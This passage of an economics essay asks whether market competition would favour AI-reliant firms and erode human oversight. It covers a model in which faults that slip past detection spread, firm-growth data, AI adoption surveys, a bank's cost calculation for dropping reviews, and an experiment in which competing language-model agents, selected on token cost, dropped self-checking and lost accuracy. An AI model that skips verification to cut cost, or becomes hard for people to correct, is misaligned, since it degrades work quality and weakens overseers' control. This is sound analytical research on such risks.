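This factor equals 1 when h = 1. Its slope is G(1 + a − h) − h g(1 + a − h), which approaches 1 as h approaches 1, because the chance of an error close to the maximum approaches zero. The factor is therefore above 1 for any small enough fault. Ely and Szentes conclude that any noise, however slight, makes the good outcome unstable and leaves zero consumption as the only stable outcome.

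To illustrate the mechanism, suppose errors range from −0.1 to 0.1, with a probability density that peaks at the midpoint and falls linearly to zero at each end.

| Copies per machine (h) | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 1.000 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 1.000 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

Halving the fault from 2% to 1% halves the machine's advantage in copying but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so small faults get through even though prices stop large ones.

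### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem doesn't include a timescale. In the example, the fastest-growing fault leads by about 0.5% per generation, so it would need up to 1,400 generations to spread from one machine in a thousand to half. If errors were a tenth as large, the lead would shrink to about 0.005% and the spread would take a hundred times as long. Better monitoring may not change the final outcome in the model, but it could delay it for a very long time.

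The collapse also depends on how buyers use the readings. They believe all machines on sale are good, so they treat a reading of 1.099 as bad luck and pay full price. Suppose instead that a regulator scrapped every machine with a reading above 1.095. The most successful design would then make about 1.005 copies, just enough to replace the one machine in 200 that the regulator scrapped, and every other design would shrink. This fixed rule would scrap some good machines by mistake, but it would prevent the collapse that market prices allow, and people would keep nearly all their consumption with the same noisy instrument.

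An even more important assumption is that people in the model can't change a machine's software. In the zero-consumption outcome, machines and electricity cost nothing, so anyone who could build or recognise a single good machine could run it for free and sell what it made. The outcome lasts only because nobody can build or recognise one. Real firms can usually rewrite their software or reinstall an older version. Hendrycks and Kulveit et al. give reasons why people might lose that ability, but Ely and Szentes assume from the start that people don't have it. Their model shows how badly a market could go wrong once people can no longer correct their machines, but not whether competition would cause people to lose that ability.

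## Does the evidence show that markets favour AI-reliant firms?

The warning about AI-reliant firms assumes that a firm with a better practice will grow at the expense of firms without it. Economists can test this assumption on any firms, whether or not they use AI. In their data, better firms tend to grow faster, but the link is surprisingly weak.

### How strongly markets select among firms

Most data on firms record revenue but not prices, so a firm that charges high prices can look efficient when it isn't. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries where they could observe each producer's quantities and prices separately. Producers that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less. Survival depended on profitability, which reflects demand for a firm's products as well as its technical efficiency.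 Earlier research had mixed demand and efficiency together, and so understated how much each affects survival. An AI-reliant bank might therefore process loans more cheaply than any competitor and still lose customers because borrowers prefer to deal with a person.

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) measured how strongly markets favour productive firms, using data from 2000 to 2007 on 36,144 manufacturers with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, the UK and the US. Productivity, defined as value added per employee, varied widely. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. With gaps this large, strong selection would quickly move business from the least productive firms to the most productive.

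An industry's productivity can rise because individual firms improve or because the more productive firms gain share. Let s_i be firm i's share of employment and π_i its productivity, with bars for averages over two consecutive years. The change in the industry's productivity is then:

ΔΠ = Σ s̄_i Δπ_i + Σ π̄_i Δs_i

The first sum measures improvement within firms, and the second the movement of employment between them. This movement accounted for 10% of productivity growth in the median French industry, 9% in the US, 6% in the UK and −1% in Germany. Nearly all the growth came from improvement within firms, whether by invention or imitation. The data didn't show which firms had closed, so these figures leave out selection by failure.

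Dosi and colleagues also found that productivity could explain 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth in the median French industry, 18% in Germany, 15% in the US and 14% in the UK. Almost all of this came from recent changes in productivity rather than its level, so firms that had long been more productive than their competitors grew hardly any faster. In the replicator equation and in Nelson and Winter's models, such firms should grow faster for as long as they stay ahead.

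Part of the explanation may be that firms in the same official industry don't all compete with each other. A small Fiat competes with other small cars, not with a Ferrari, so selection could be strong within each segment but invisible in the industry as a whole. Many firms may also have little interest in growing. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010) found that efficient French and Italian manufacturers earned persistently higher profits but hardly turned them into faster growth. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich's *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (2025) found that growth in fixed assets rose with labour productivity only up to a point and then fell. Unlike the firms in Nelson and Winter's growth model, real firms often don't seem to reinvest what they earn.

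The link between productivity and growth looks stronger among young US firms. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, studied about two million yearly observations of US manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010. They compared a plant whose productivity was one standard deviation above its industry's average with an average plant. In the 1990s, the more productive plant's employment grew 16 percentage points faster over a year if it belonged to a young high-tech firm, and about 5 points faster if it belonged to an older one. By the 2000s, these leads had dropped to 9 and 3 points. The growth measure counts a closed plant as losing all its jobs, so it includes selection by failure.

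European data show a similar pattern. Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025), in *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, estimated that employment had become less responsive to productivity in most of 19 countries, though the decline was statistically clear in only about half of them. The movement of jobs between existing firms also fell by an average of 21%.

### How fast firm growth alone would spread a practice

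These estimates provide realistic numbers for the formula for how fast a practice spreads. Suppose AI-reliant firms are permanently 10% more productive than other firms and nobody copies them. Biondi and colleagues cite a US estimate of 0.08 for the effect of productivity (in logarithms) on yearly employment growth in the 2000s, and their own European estimates range from 0.01 to 0.15. At 0.08, a 10% productivity lead adds about 0.8 percentage points to yearly employment growth. The last two rows of the table use the growth leads that Decker and colleagues found for young high-tech firms, divided by the standard deviation of productivity.

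| Effect of productivity on growth | Extra growth per year | Time from 10% to 90% of an industry |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest European estimate (0.01) | 0.1 points | about 4,600 years |
| US estimate for the 2000s (0.08) | 0.8 points | about 580 years |
| Strongest European estimate (0.15) | 1.4 points | about 310 years |
| Young US high-tech firms, 2000s (0.225) | 2.1 points | about 205 years |
| Young US high-tech firms, 1990s (0.40) | 3.8 points | about 115 years |

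These times are illustrations, not forecasts. Employment is an imperfect measure of growth for AI-reliant firms, which may expand without hiring, and a larger productivity lead would shorten the times. But even firms twice as productive as their rivals would need about 80 years at the US estimate.

The findings of Dosi and colleagues imply that, if only changes in productivity matter, a one-off improvement of 10% would raise a firm's sales by about 2% and then have no further effect. The growth of firms using a better practice would therefore never spread it through the industry. To keep gaining market share, AI-reliant firms would have to widen their productivity lead every year, which could happen if AI models keep improving and some firms keep refusing to use them.

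### Do firms that use AI do better?

AI use has spread among firms far faster than in any row of that table. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures that put the share of US businesses using AI at a quarter overall and above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Differences in growth between firms can't explain that much spread in a few years, so most of it must have come from existing firms deciding to adopt AI.

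Other surveys give higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the executives' firms used AI. Probably few of these firms are AI-reliant, since a bank, for example, can use a chatbot to help draft its letters without handing over its lending decisions. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow at most firms and consisted mostly of subscriptions.

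Firms report modest benefits from AI so far. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share was flat.

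Baslandze and colleagues call this a productivity paradox, economists' term for when a technology is widely used but doesn't seem to show up in productivity figures. They think this is probably because revenue takes time to arrive. The executives' answers may also understate what a firm could gain now, since they cover the past three years and so include AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Larger gains would change market shares only if some firms made them and others didn't.

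Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would probably exaggerate AI's benefits. In *Firm Data on AI*, younger and more productive firms were especially likely to use AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, analysed a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 US manufacturing plants, of which 22.8% reported any AI use as of 2021. Larger plants and those with more structured management were more likely to use it. Such plants might well have done better than others even if they hadn't used AI.

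The same team comes closer to measuring cause and effect in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), which uses Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Performance followed a J-curve, falling after plants adopted AI and improving only later. The April 2025 version of the paper describes the evidence for this pattern as causal. Productivity and profitability fell in the short run. Unfinished goods piled up, and plants invested in robots and shed workers. Early adopters that got through the initial losses grew faster over time, on average.

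That condition makes the later growth hard to interpret. Suppose ten plants of equal size adopt AI, three close, and the other seven each grow by 20%. Anyone who studied only the survivors would conclude that AI helps plants grow, although the ten plants together have shrunk by 16%.

A J-curve should also slow imitation. Firms that copy whatever has recently earned the most would see a new adopter losing money and decide not to copy it. Firms with large cash reserves would have an advantage, because they could survive the losses until the gains arrived. These results may not apply to AI agents in offices. The data end in 2021, and a bank that automates its lending doesn't have to install robots or rebuild a production line.

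### Are people still checking?

A firm can use AI heavily and still keep people in charge of it. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is notable because an AI developer has the skills and the motive to automate its own programming.

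The figure is limited evidence about control. It covers one company at one time, so it doesn't show whether people are becoming less involved. It also measures whether people took part, not how much they understood. A programmer who rejects the AI's plan and one who approves it at a glance might both count as steering. The share could stay at 88% while people's checks became less and less thorough.

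Whether a firm gains by dropping a check depends on what the check costs and what it prevents. Suppose that reviewing an AI's decision costs c, that the review catches a mistake with probability p, and that an uncaught mistake costs the firm L. The review pays for itself if:

p × L > c

If a bank spends $20 on each review and one review in 500 catches a bad decision, reviewing is worthwhile only if a bad decision costs the bank more than $10,000. As the AI improves, fewer reviews catch a bad decision, so each is worth less to the bank. Hendrycks predicts that this pressure will lead firms to cut oversight. The bank's calculation also leaves out any harm to borrowers, so the bank can profit by dropping a review even when the total savings to the bank and its borrowers would exceed the review's cost.

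### An experiment with competing agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what competition does when mistakes carry a large penalty and when they carry none. Each simulated market had 20 AI agents, all running on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

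Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, it paid no fines but was charged 1 unit for each token it wrote (a short piece of text, often part of a word).

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and a new agent replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In Nelson and Winter's terms, the prompts worked like routines, and the market combined selection with imperfect imitation. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rules, so they could not plan or scheme.

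Repeated rewriting might change the prompts even without competition, so Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition with no money. In this condition, they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
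| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection may explain only part of the rise in accuracy in the accuracy market. Accuracy rose about half as much in the neutral condition, which had no selection. That smaller rise was not statistically significant across ten runs, but rewriting may tend to make prompts more elaborate and answers more careful. Accuracy in the last round was still significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, while token use did not differ significantly.

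The collapse in the token market is more convincing because it went against this drift. It was also more uniform, with all 20 agents in the last round descending from a single starting agent in eight of the ten runs. This never happened in the neutral condition. The process had probably not finished, since an agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens to break even. At an average of 160, the typical agent was still losing 60 units a round.

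Accuracy fell in the token market, although no rule rewarded wrong answers, because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, so selection on one also changes the other. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, which takes more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from competition. In the Price equation, the covariance between accuracy and number of copies was negative even though accuracy had no price.

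Competition on token use removed the agents' habit of checking their own work. Late prompts in the token market included "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations".

Müller and colleagues fear that the most capable AI systems also tend to be the hardest to understand or correct. If the same is true of the cheapest systems, competition on cost could erode human control in the same way. The experiment doesn't test for this correlation. It measured the accuracy of AI agents, and no person supervised them in any condition.

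Selection in the experiment was also much harsher than anything in the data on real firms. In the token market, about two of the 20 agents went bankrupt in each round, and every replacement copied one of the most profitable survivors. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, in a design they describe as deliberately minimal. Above all, their markets had no customers who could reject a wrong answer. A real service that was wrong nine times out of ten would soon lose its buyers if they could tell. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents that do poor work are less likely to succeed where somebody checks it, but point out that in some fields people can't check it or don't bother.

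Their results allow a rough estimate of how much verification would be enough. Suppose a market charges one unit per token and also fines mistakes. A careful agent from the accuracy market writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6% of the time, while a terse agent from the token market writes 160 and is wrong 90% of the time. The careful agent pays 283 units more for tokens but makes 0.84 fewer mistakes per task, so it comes out ahead if the average fine per mistake is more than 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units. If the fine were 500 units and applied only to mistakes that customers caught, they would have to catch about two-thirds of them for the careful agent to come out ahead. If they caught only half, the terse agent would do better and spread.
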